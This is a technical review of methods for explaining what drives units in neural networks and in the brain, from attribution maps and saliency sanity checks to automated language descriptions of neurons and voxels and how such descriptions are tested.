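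The gradient is misleading where the response has levelled off. Suppose a unit's response rises with the contrast of an edge, as f(x) = 2x, until the contrast x reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. At full contrast, a small change in contrast doesn't change the response, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank, even though the edge is the only thing driving the unit.

*Integrated gradients* deals with this by fading the image in from a baseline x̄, such as a black picture, and adding up the gradients along the way:

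IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1. The edge receives the whole response. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the unit's response to the image and its response to the baseline.

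The choice of baseline matters for the same reason the choice of comparison images matters in a localizer. If the baseline is black, xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels always get an attribution of zero. Ponce and colleagues evolved a small black square for one site, and that site's map would show nothing at the square. A grey or white baseline would fix this case but cause the same problem for grey or white features.

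### Do the maps depend on the network?

An attribution map of a bird often outlines the bird, but this is weak evidence that the attribution method works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that an edge detector also outlines the bird, even though it has no access to the network whose decision the map should explain.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output, and makes a new map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained the trained network should change completely. The second test trains a network on images whose labels have been shuffled. The network memorises the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on its training images, but does no better than chance on new ones.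 Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures stayed the same even when every weight was random. It calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures clean and detailed.

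With integrated gradients, randomisation changed the signs of the values so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. But if one ignored the signs, as many displays do, the bird was still recognisable. This is because the method multiplies by the factor (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), which is a copy of the image. On a picture of a white digit with a black background and a black baseline, this factor is zero everywhere outside the digit, so the map must have the shape of the digit whatever the network computes.

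*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test also depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The revised tests used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for an untrained one. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct map would be.

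Randomisation remains a standard check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, includes both tests, and two newer methods pass the first. In *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), the similarity to the original map fell significantly as more layers were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity for a new network and interprets this as a sign that the network uses the highlighted regions. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a method that highlighted pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would also pass perfectly.

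For neurons and voxels, researchers can also check the maps without random weights, by comparing units that share one network and differ only in their readouts. If units with quite different selectivity have similar maps for the same image, the maps mostly reflect the image or the shared network.

### Comparing two images that drive the same unit

Even a correct map of one image shows only which part drives the response. If it highlights the handle of a jug, the neuron could be responding to the handle's curve, thinness or colour. Lappe and colleagues narrow this down with a second image that drives the same unit. When an *out-of-category image*, such as a picture of a chair, excites a body-selective site, they look for features that the object shares with a body and that contribute to the site's response.

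Their method, parallel backpropagation, starts from the readout. The predicted response is ŷ = ⟨a, w⟩, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the latent features:

∂ŷ/∂x = Σᵢ wᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x

This map doesn't suit Lappe and colleagues' purpose because it can highlight pixels that would increase a feature the image hardly contains, and it doesn't take the second image into account. They therefore replace the weights wᵢ.

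They first need to find a suitable body. The usual measure of similarity between two lists of features is the cosine, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. It treats all features equally, including those the unit ignores. Lappe and colleagues multiply every feature by its readout weight first, which gives the *neuron-specific similarity*:

s = ⟨a_out ⊙ w, a_in ⊙ w⟩ / (|a_out ⊙ w| |a_in ⊙ w|)

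Here a_out holds the features of the object, a_in holds those of the body, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Each feature's share of this similarity then becomes its weight in the map:

βᵢ = (a_out,ᵢ wᵢ)(a_in,ᵢ wᵢ) / (|a_out ⊙ w| |a_in ⊙ w|)

The table shows an invented example with a shiny metal coat stand, a monkey, and three features. Real latent features have no names, so these names only make the example easier to follow.

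| Feature | w | a_out (coat stand) | a_in (monkey) | a_out ⊙ w | a_in ⊙ w | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long thin extension | 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Fur | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shine | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary cosine similarity is 3 / (3.61 × 2.5), or 0.33, because the coat stand has a lot of shine and the monkey has a lot of fur. The neuron-specific similarity is 1.92 / (1.6 × 1.22), or 0.99, so the two images are nearly identical for this unit. Only the first feature has a weight above zero, so the maps highlight the coat stand's arms and the monkey's limbs.

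The map for the object is

I = Σᵢ βᵢ ∂a_out,ᵢ/∂x

and the map for the body uses the same weights with the gradients of the body's features. Before adding the gradients together, Lappe and colleagues smooth each one and scale it to a length of 1. This puts a limit on the brightness of the map. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, so

|I| ≤ Σᵢ βᵢ × 1 = s.

The derivation requires that no βᵢ is negative. This holds if no latent feature is negative, as is usual in networks of this kind.

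If the monkey sits huddled with its limbs tucked in, its features might be (0.1, 2, 0). Its neuron-specific similarity to the coat stand falls to 0.37, and the map's length is at most 0.37. A poor match therefore produces a faint map here, whereas an ordinary display rescales every map to full brightness, so the best match looks convincing even if it is poor.

A map can also be faint when the similarity is high, because two shared features may depend on the same pixels in opposite ways and cancel out. Each readout weight wᵢ appears twice in βᵢ, so its sign is lost, and a feature that suppresses the unit gets as much weight as one that excites it equally strongly. If both images contain a suppressive feature, the map will highlight it. Anyone using the method on neurons with strong suppression, like those Karantzas and colleagues describe, would need to check the signs separately.

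### What objects share with bodies

Lappe and colleagues recorded from two body-selective regions, one posterior and one anterior, in the temporal lobes of two monkeys. In the first phase, the monkeys saw the 475 pictures of the computer-generated macaque in many poses and from many viewpoints. For each recording channel, the researchers fitted a readout to 400 of these pictures and used the rest to select and test the model. They then used the model to predict the channel's response to 6,857 objects, and chose those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, plus the object most similar to the body that had driven the channel best. In the second phase, they showed the monkeys the chosen objects and recorded the responses.

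Although the models had never been fitted to objects, their predictions correlated significantly and positively with the recorded responses in 93.7% of channels in the posterior region and 95.3% in the anterior one. This is good evidence that the same features at least partly drive the responses to bodies and to objects. It is less informative about how large a part they play, because a correlation can be significant without being strong, and choosing objects with extreme predictions probably made one easier to detect than a random selection would have.

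The maps mostly highlighted parts of bodies. Long structures on objects matched arms and shoulders, and other object parts matched tails, heads or torsos. Some channels responded to stubby objects, which matched crouching monkeys with no limbs sticking out. This is more specific than the earlier finding that body-selective neurons prefer spiky things. Some shared features were too diffuse to name.

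For one object shown twice in the results, the maps highlight a part that matches a monkey's leg for one channel and a part that matches a torso for another. The maps therefore reflect the individual readouts as well as the picture. The maps stayed faint for objects that shared no detectable feature with a channel's best bodies, as they must given the limit on their brightness.

Lappe and colleagues checked the method in two ways. They replaced the plain gradient with integrated gradients, leaving out the multiplication by the image, and obtained almost identical maps. They also built six artificial units, each with a readout that favoured one category, and the maps highlighted features common in that category. Both checks concern the model. For future work, Lappe and colleagues suggest the direct test, which is to show the monkeys the highlighted fragments on their own, as Popivanov and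 colleagues did with Bubbles.

### Using the method without a preferred category

Lappe and colleagues call their procedure "class-agnostic", and none of its formulas includes a category, so researchers could use them for faces or buildings as easily as for bodies. But the published procedure needs a preferred category in three steps. The researchers select channels that respond more to bodies than to objects, fit the readout to pictures of bodies, and search for the matching image among bodies. For a unit that nobody has characterised, researchers wouldn't know which category to use in these steps.

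The images that produce the unit's strongest responses could be used for this purpose instead. The following procedure is inferred from the published method, and Lappe and colleagues did not test it.

1. Record the unit's responses to a broad set of images and fit the readout to all kinds of image together. If the model predicts new images poorly, stop there.
2. Rank the images by their recorded responses, using half of the repeated presentations. Check the ranking on the other half, because some images will come out on top by chance.
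3. Calculate the neuron-specific similarity between every two of the strongest 20 or so images. If the images fall into separate groups, the unit may have several unrelated preferences, and each group needs its own analysis.
4. Within a group, choose pairs with high neuron-specific similarity and low ordinary similarity, and make the maps for those pairs.
5. Keep the features that recur across many pairs and have positive readout weights.
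6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the readout weights shuffled. Anything that still appears comes from the images or the network.
7. Show the unit the highlighted part alone, and the image without it.

The fourth step matters most. Two photographs of faces share eyes, skin, a mouth and a rounded outline, so a map of what they have in common gives little information about which feature drives the unit. The coat stand and the monkey share almost nothing except that feature. For the roundness unit, an orange and a round face have a neuron-specific similarity of 1, all of it from roundness. The eyes contribute nothing because their readout weight is 0.

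Like any analysis based on an encoding model, this one still depends on which features the network computes and which images the researcher has collected.

### Attention as a map

A different approach builds the map into the encoding model. The models in question are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and represent each patch j as a list of numbers, or *token*. Each voxel has a learned query q, and each token yields a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The model calculates

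gⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query, and passes on the weighted sum Σⱼ gⱼvⱼ. The attention weights gⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so they form a ready-made map of the patches from which the voxel's prediction draws.

Adeli and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used transformers to study human visual cortex in 2025. According to Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, both studies characterise voxels by recurring patterns in attention maps, without testing whether the highlighted parts of the image cause the model's prediction. They add that Luo and colleagues' validation mainly confirms agreement with the known category preference of the surrounding brain region, which leaves finer differences between voxels untested.

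A patch's attention weight can differ a lot from its contribution to the predicted response. Suppose a voxel's attention weights are 0.9 for a patch of sky and 0.1 for a face. If the readout turns the value of the sky patch into 0.1 and that of the face into 5, the contributions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The attention map would highlight the sky, although most of the predicted response comes from the face.

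### MINE: from patches to words

Grosbard and colleagues also use attention in their encoding model, but rank the patches by integrated gradients. Their method, MINE, starts from LLaVA, a network that gives written answers to questions about pictures. LLaVA represents each picture with 576 tokens of 4,096 numbers each. Grosbard and colleagues trained one attention layer on these tokens to predict the fMRI responses of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They modelled 83,071 voxels with a noise ceiling of at least 0.4, chosen partly by their position in the brain and partly with category localizers.

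The model explains 30% of the variance in the average voxel, or about 54% of what the noise ceiling allows. A similar model given people's captions instead of the images explains 5.5 percentage points less. This is a reason to be wary of methods that start by replacing an image with a caption, since the caption leaves out details that help predict the response.

For each voxel and picture, MINE then works as follows:

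1. Integrated gradients ranks the 576 tokens by their contribution to the predicted response. The baseline is an average token from ImageNet pictures.
2. The top 50 tokens go through LLaVA's own output stage, which scores every word in its vocabulary. Each token keeps its 10 highest-scoring words.
3. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives the resulting 500 words and writes a short description of what drives the voxel in that picture.

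No one supplies a list of categories, but the vocabulary and habits of both language models still limit the description. Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge that LLaVA tends to use words that were common in its training, such as "person" rather than "torso" or "neck". A token's position is also only a rough guide to location in the image, because LLaVA mixes information between tokens in its earlier layers. The token for one patch can therefore carry information about the rest of the scene.

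Grosbard and colleagues tested whether the top tokens matter by replacing them with the average token. Replacing the top 50, about 9% of the total, reduced the explained variance by 27.4%. However, the model predicted the responses less well from the top tokens alone than from the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Grosbard and colleagues suggest that random tokens give a coarse impression of the whole picture, while the top ones convey a single feature, but they did not test this.

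They also tried the method on eight artificial units that they had trained to detect classes such as aeroplanes and cars, so they knew what each unit preferred. The descriptions named the right class for all eight units, but they also named other things, such as runways and service vehicles for the aeroplane unit and parking meters for the car unit. It isn't clear whether the units had learned to use this context or whether the descriptions just included things that often appear near planes and cars.

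The main tests change the picture. In one, an image generator drew new pictures from the descriptions, and the encoding model predicted the voxel's response to them. Pictures based on the top tokens came closer to the response recorded for the original than pictures based on random or bottom-ranked tokens. In another, an image editor removed the described feature from pictures that drove the voxel strongly, or added it to pictures that didn't. The predicted response fell or rose as expected. Grosbard and colleagues express the effect of an addition as

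faithfulness = (response after the edit − response before) / (response to the preferred picture − response before).

If the weak picture has a predicted response of 0.2, the preferred one 1.2 and the edited one 0.7, the added feature accounts for half of the difference. Features from the top tokens scored significantly higher than features from random tokens. The comparison with random tokens is important because an editor rarely changes just one thing. For example, an editor instructed to add a surfer will probably add water too.

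For each voxel, Claude Haiku 4.5 then combined the descriptions from the most successful edits into a general profile. Edits based on the profiles raised the predicted response even more than edits based on single pictures. Grosbard and colleagues conclude that the profiles capture the voxels' selectivity faithfully. However, the comparison favours the profiles, because the profiles came from the quarter of edits with the highest faithfulness and the researchers tested them on the same weak pictures.

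All of these edits changed a model's predictions, and no one in the scanner saw an edited picture. Grosbard and colleagues call their analysis "causal at the model level but correlational with respect to the brain". If the model predicts a voxel's response from surfboards because surfboards usually appear with people, removing the surfboard will lower the prediction, whether or not it would lower the brain's response.

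For regions that localizers label as selective for faces, places and bodies, the profiles broadly agree with the labels and add detail. Within one face-selective region, one voxel's profile emphasizes glasses, hats and hair, and another's emphasizes the faces of horses, dogs and cats. The profiles of the four word-selective regions don't match their label. Their shared profiles describe people, animals and sport, and none includes writing. One reason may be that the regions overlap. Grosbard and colleagues list the features that distinguish each voxel from the others in its region, and the five voxels listed for the first word-selective region also appear in the list for a face-selective region. One of these voxels is distinguished by uniforms and people behind glass in the face list, but by people behind glass and horses in the word list.

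## Can a unit's selectivity be put into words without a fixed list of concepts?

MINE needs no list of categories, but the first automatic methods for describing units required researchers to list every possible description before they looked at a unit.

### A dictionary of labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged several collections of labelled photographs into a dictionary of visual concepts called Broden. It contains 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. For most of these concepts, the labels show which pixels belong to them.

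A unit in a convolutional network gives one activation for each position in the image. Network Dissection finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset, and marks those positions. It then compares the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry a given label:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This is the *intersection over union* (IoU), with both areas added up over all the images. It is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04.

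Suppose the invented roundness unit marks 10,000 pixels, and the dictionary has an entry for wheels but none for round things. Wheels cover 3,000 pixels, and the unit marks 1,500 of them. The IoU is

1,500 / (10,000 + 3,000 − 1,500) = 0.13,

which is three times the cut-off. If no other entry scores higher, the unit goes down as a wheel detector, although 85% of the pixels it marks are not wheels. An entry for round things might have scored far higher, but the method cannot return a concept that is missing from the dictionary. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching such a concept will score badly.

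The cut-off also excludes some concepts that are in the dictionary. A unit marks only 0.5% of positions, so if black covers 20% of all pixels, the IoU for black cannot exceed 0.5/20, or 0.025. This is below the cut-off, so even a unit that marks only black pixels would not get the label.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people whether each one described most of the 15 image patches that activated its unit most strongly. They used only units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. People could still describe the first-layer units well, but the dictionary had too few words for simple patterns. The method labeled one unit in a later layer "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal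 lines".

A larger list of concepts is less limiting. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human labels with the output of a segmentation network that can outline whatever concept the user names, then combines the concepts with logical operators. The user still has to specify the concepts.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for outlines. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to turn a matching picture and text into similar lists of numbers. The dot product of the two lists, Iᵢ · Tⱼ, measures how well image i fits phrase j. For each phrase, CLIP-Dissect calculates this fit for every image in a collection. It then labels the unit with the phrase whose pattern of fits across the images most resembles the unit's pattern of activations. A phrase such as "round" can be added to the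 list of phrases without labelling any images, but someone still has to think of it.

### From a list to free text

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced a fixed list of concepts with people's descriptions of units. They took the 15 images that activated each unit most, highlighted the active regions and asked people what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Hernandez and colleagues then trained their method, MILAN, on these descriptions.

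An ordinary captioning model would choose the description d that is most probable given the regions E. This favours phrases that fit almost anything, so MILAN also takes into account how common a description is in general:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Suppose that, for a set of regions, the probability of "animals" is 2% and that of "grass near animals" is 1%. Across all units, the probability of "animals" is 1% and that of "grass near animals" is 0.01%. Choosing by probability alone would give "animals". With λ = 0.2, the value that Hernandez and colleagues used, "animals" scores −2.99 and "grass near animals" scores −2.76, so the more specific phrase is chosen. One of the units they studied responded to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

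On networks left out of its training, MILAN agreed with people's descriptions better than Network Dissection did, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 on a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.21 to 0.25. It also described a unit that responded to splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent in Broden. On unfamiliar material, however, it labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes produced vague phrases such as "similar color patterns". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, point out that MILAN's dependence on a special set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

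### Methods that test their own descriptions

The 15 images that activate a unit most may fit several descriptions equally well. A researcher would normally make new images to decide between them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent, MAIA, that automates this step. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write and run short programs. These can retrieve the unit's top 15 photographs, generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures and record the unit's activation for each one. For example, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or add antelope horns to a horse. It then revises its hypothesis and runs another experiment.

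Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks. They used each description to predict which of a set of newly generated pictures would activate the unit. In all three networks, the pictures chosen with MAIA's descriptions activated the units more strongly than those chosen with MILAN's, and often as strongly as those chosen with descriptions by human experts who had used the same tools.

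MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images. An agent testing whether the roundness unit responds to clocks might generate ten clocks, get ten strong responses and stop. It would find the mistake only by testing other round objects, such as a plate or an orange. Rott Shaham and colleagues reduced the risk by letting MAIA pass images to a new instance of GPT-4V without access to the earlier experiments.

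The approach is still in use. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's tools and works with newer models, and *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual features with a version of MAIA that stops after 25 rounds.

A simpler loop has produced some of the best recent results for artificial units. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1,000 class names of ImageNet and keeps the five whose photographs activate the unit most, plus five chosen at random. A small language model proposes a new phrase based on these names and their scores. An image generator then makes five pictures of the phrase, and the unit's mean activation to them is the phrase's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best three phrases, and the highest-scoring phrase becomes the label. For one unit,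 the loop started from names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting".

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six networks. They used the benchmark from *CoSy*, which generates pictures from a label and measures how often these pictures activate the unit more than control images do. LINE scored 0.95 on average and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. Describe-and-Dissect, a method from 2025 that captions cropped regions of the top images, scored 0.76, though a bug lowered its results on two of the networks. The comparison did not include MAIA. The benchmark and LINE use the same image generator, which gives LINE an advantage. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

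A second test used no generated images. It used a network similar to CLIP to score how well a unit's label fit each image in a large collection, then correlated those scores with the unit's activations. The average correlation was about 0.05 for LINE and 0.02 to 0.04 for the other methods. Even LINE's labels therefore give, on average, very little information about how a unit responds to most images.

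LINE can in principle return any phrase, but the language model supplied the winning label for only a quarter of the units. For the rest, the winning label was one of the ImageNet class names that the search had started from. Such a label may be right for units deep in a network that sorts images into those classes, but half of the six networks were trained on other images. The search can also fail when the starting names have too little to do with the right label, as happened for a unit that responded to graduation attire.

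### Captions for voxels

BrainSCUBA and LaVCa, two methods for describing voxels, use almost the same encoding model. Both scale CLIP's latent features e to a length of 1 and use a linear readout w to predict the voxel's response from them.

Luo, Tarr and colleagues (2023), in *BrainSCUBA*, work backwards from the readout. The predicted response is e·w + b, where b is a constant, so it is highest when e points in the same direction as w:

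e* = w / |w|

If w is (3, 4), for example, e* is (0.6, 0.8) and the predicted response is 5 + b. Usually no photograph has exactly these numbers, so BrainSCUBA averages the CLIP features of two million photographs, giving the most weight to those closest to e*. A captioning model then turns the average into a sentence, which describes a blend of photographs rather than any single one.

*LaVCa* (Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi, 2025) searches about 1.7 million photographs for those predicted to produce the highest responses, and uses a model to caption each one separately. A language model extracts keywords that the captions share, and a filter removes those that match the readout poorly. Another model combines the remaining keywords, up to five, into a sentence.

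Matsuyama and colleagues tested LaVCa and BrainSCUBA on recorded brain responses. If a voxel's caption is accurate, photographs with similar captions should produce stronger responses. They ranked the photographs by this similarity and correlated the ranking with the responses, using the 5,000 best-predicted voxels in each of four people. The average correlation was 0.26 for LaVCa and 0.23 for BrainSCUBA, and about 0.04 when they shuffled the captions between voxels. A version of LaVCa with one keyword also scored 0.23, so the improvement seems to come from describing several things at once. LaVCa's advantage is modest, and Matsuyama and colleagues had rebuilt BrainSCUBA with a different image collection.

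LaVCa's captions also used more words in total, 16,922 compared with 3,193. The larger vocabulary is useful if voxels differ in ways that a smaller one would hide, but more varied captions are not necessarily more accurate.

BrainSCUBA's nouns match what localizers had already found. Voxels in place regions get words for scenes, and voxels in body regions get words for bodies and activities. Luo and colleagues also generated images from the captions and used CLIP to sort them into five categories. In both participants for whom they report this test, at least 99% of the images for place regions fell into the expected category. For word regions, the figures were 55% and 34%. One of the most common nouns for voxels in word and food regions was "close", from the phrase "close-up", which describes how a photograph was taken rather than anything in it.

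### Descriptions of neurons in V1 and V4

Lad and colleagues applied this kind of method to single neurons in the macaque, and described what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it. They used digital twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons from the recordings of Karantzas and colleagues, again keeping only neurons that the twins predicted well. The procedure for each neuron was:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The 15 highest and 15 lowest go to the next step, but the lowest only for neurons with enough resting activity to suppress.
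2. Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a detailed caption for each photograph, with colours, textures, positions and proportions. The instructions ask for enough detail to recreate the picture.
3. Gemini reads only the captions and writes a hypothesis about what excites the neuron and, where relevant, what suppresses it.
4. Gemini turns each hypothesis into 15 prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, draws them.
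5. A program rotates each new image through the full circle, shifts it slightly and changes its size by up to 10%. It keeps the version with the most extreme predicted response.
6. The twin's response to the best of these images is ranked among its responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best image passed each threshold. For the control, Lad and colleagues rotated, shifted and resized random photographs in the same way.

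| Area and hypothesis | Threshold | Images from the hypothesis | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excitation | above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppression | below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The large gap in most rows shows that the hypotheses contain information about what the twins respond to. But the figures are more generous than they look, because only the best image counts. A random photograph has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%. The best of 15 therefore has a chance of

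1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%,

even without any rotation. The control figures are much lower than this, so they can't be for the best of 15 random photographs. Against this stricter standard, the results for excitation still hold up well. By chance, the best of 15 photographs would pass the 99th percentile for about 14% of neurons, compared with the 84.4% that Lad and colleagues found in V4.

The result for suppression in V1 is less convincing, since 56.6% is hardly more than would be expected from the best of 15 random photographs. At the 1st percentile, however, the result is 47.8%, again compared with about 14% by chance. The descriptions of suppression seem to work very well for roughly half of these neurons and hardly at all for the rest.

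The twin selects the photographs and also tests the images made from their descriptions. Suppose a twin wrongly predicts strong responses to glossy spheres. It will select photographs of glossy spheres, Gemini will describe them, Imagen will draw more, and the twin will confirm the hypothesis. Random photographs would still score low, so the control would not reveal the error. Lad and colleagues argue that similar twins have made correct predictions when experimenters showed new images to real neurons, but agree that their own descriptions still need this test. The 96.1% also leaves out V4 neurons with poor twins, and corresponds to 197 neurons, about half of those recorded in V4.

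Researchers already knew roughly what V1 neurons respond to. The hypotheses mostly described edges of a particular orientation, the fineness of a pattern, and whether it was light on dark or the reverse. Lad and colleagues treat this as a check, since the method was given no information about V1. The result shows that the method can describe simple patterns even though it starts from photographs of objects, and that it doesn't label every neuron a detector of objects such as birds or wheels.

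This result is weaker evidence that the method would discover something unknown. The instructions for writing hypotheses directed Gemini to orientation, size and contrast, and Lad and colleagues had refined these instructions on a small set of V4 neurons. Because of the rotation in step 5, a hypothesis can also pass with the wrong angle or no angle. A stricter test would compare the described angle with the one measured using gratings, as Ponce and colleagues did for their evolved images.

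### How categories return

As with MINE, these descriptions reflect the biases of the models that write them. According to Lad and colleagues, when models describe images, they tend to emphasize objects and scenes over exact shapes. They also have trouble identifying what many images have in common, particularly features such as the angle of a contour. Lad and colleagues therefore had Gemini compare captions instead of images. But a feature missing from the captions can't appear in the hypothesis unless Gemini guesses it.

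Brief captions of the roundness unit's top photographs might mention a wall clock, a dinner plate and a bicycle wheel without using the word "round". A model given these captions would have to infer roundness from what it has learned about clocks and plates, and it could just as easily infer that the unit responds to household objects. This is a particular problem for LaVCa, which uses a brief description of each photograph. Grosbard and colleagues make a related criticism of methods based on CLIP, since CLIP learned from short captions.

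The detailed captions that Lad and colleagues used are more likely to mention the shape. They also told Gemini to describe visible features and avoid category names, for example by describing a glossy, dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of naming an eye. The hypothesis for one V4 neuron nevertheless describes an "eye-like" feature. This may be convenient shorthand for such a sphere, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the neuron detects eyes.

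The collection of photographs also reintroduces categories. If it contains 900 clocks and 100 other round things, and the roundness unit responds equally to all of them, about 13 or 14 of its top 15 photographs will be clocks. Even an accurate captioner would then describe the unit as selective for clocks. A different collection could produce a different description of the same unit.

Lad and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet, and their V4 twins use a network trained on it. They add that the training data of Gemini and Imagen probably overlap with it heavily. Things that are common in ImageNet are therefore easy for the twin to model, for Gemini to describe and for Imagen to draw, so their outputs could be consistent with one another without being right about the neuron. Lad and colleagues reply that random ImageNet photographs share these advantages and still score much lower,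 but they accept that this doesn't show whether the descriptions would hold for other kinds of image, such as scientific pictures or artworks.

### Features without a name

A description built from simpler words can capture a feature that has no name of its own. Examples are "grass near animals" and "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which MILAN produced for another unit. With enough words, one could describe any picture pixel by pixel, so the question is whether a description short enough to understand can still predict the unit's responses.

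Lad and colleagues measured how much information is lost when pictures are put into words. They calculated the similarity between each pair of neurons from the activity that each neuron's top photographs produce across the whole population. They repeated the calculation using visual features of the photographs, the captions and the short hypotheses. The table shows how well each of these three sets of similarities correlates with the set based on neural activity.

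| Area | Visual features | Captions | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| V1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

In V4, turning the photographs into captions loses information, but shortening the captions loses no more. In V1, the captions retain most of the information, but reducing them to short hypotheses loses more than half of what remains. This is plausible for neurons that differ mainly in the angle and spacing of the stripes they prefer, because a phrase like "fine diagonal stripes" fits many of them equally well.

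The failures in V1 may have causes other than a lack of names, since words can express an angle or a spacing exactly, with numbers. Gemini may not notice the right angle, or Imagen may not draw it when asked. Lad and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate these explanations. They also suggest that many unrelated patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, in which case any single description would be incomplete. To learn more, a program could replace Imagen and draw stripes with exactly the angle and spacing given in the hypothesis. If those stripes suppressed the neuron, the words would have been good enough and the problem would have been in the image generation.

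## How can a description of a unit be tested?

A description of a unit can be wrong in several ways. It may be too narrow, as when a unit that responds to anything round is described as a clock detector, or it may be too broad. It may name something that often appears alongside the feature the unit responds to. A description can also be right about what excites a unit but give a false impression of how much the unit matters to the rest of the network. A test that detects one of these errors often misses the others.

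### Can people predict a unit's response?

If people can see a real pattern in the images that activate a unit most, they should be able to guess how the unit will respond to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised by gradient ascent.

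In the first experiment, 10 people judged 45 units. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthesised images (guessing would give 50%). Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people judged 80 units and were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthesised images. Participants who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't, and units hand-picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than units picked at random.

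Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images.

Scores this high show that the pattern in a unit's top images is not wholly imaginary, since an imaginary pattern would not help participants with new photographs. But participants never had to say what the pattern was. They could choose the photograph that looked most like the references overall, without knowing which feature mattered. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants got the answer right.

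Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task online with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks' units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's. Synthesised references were again less helpful. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that a synthesised visualisation can misrepresent a unit's behaviour on natural images.

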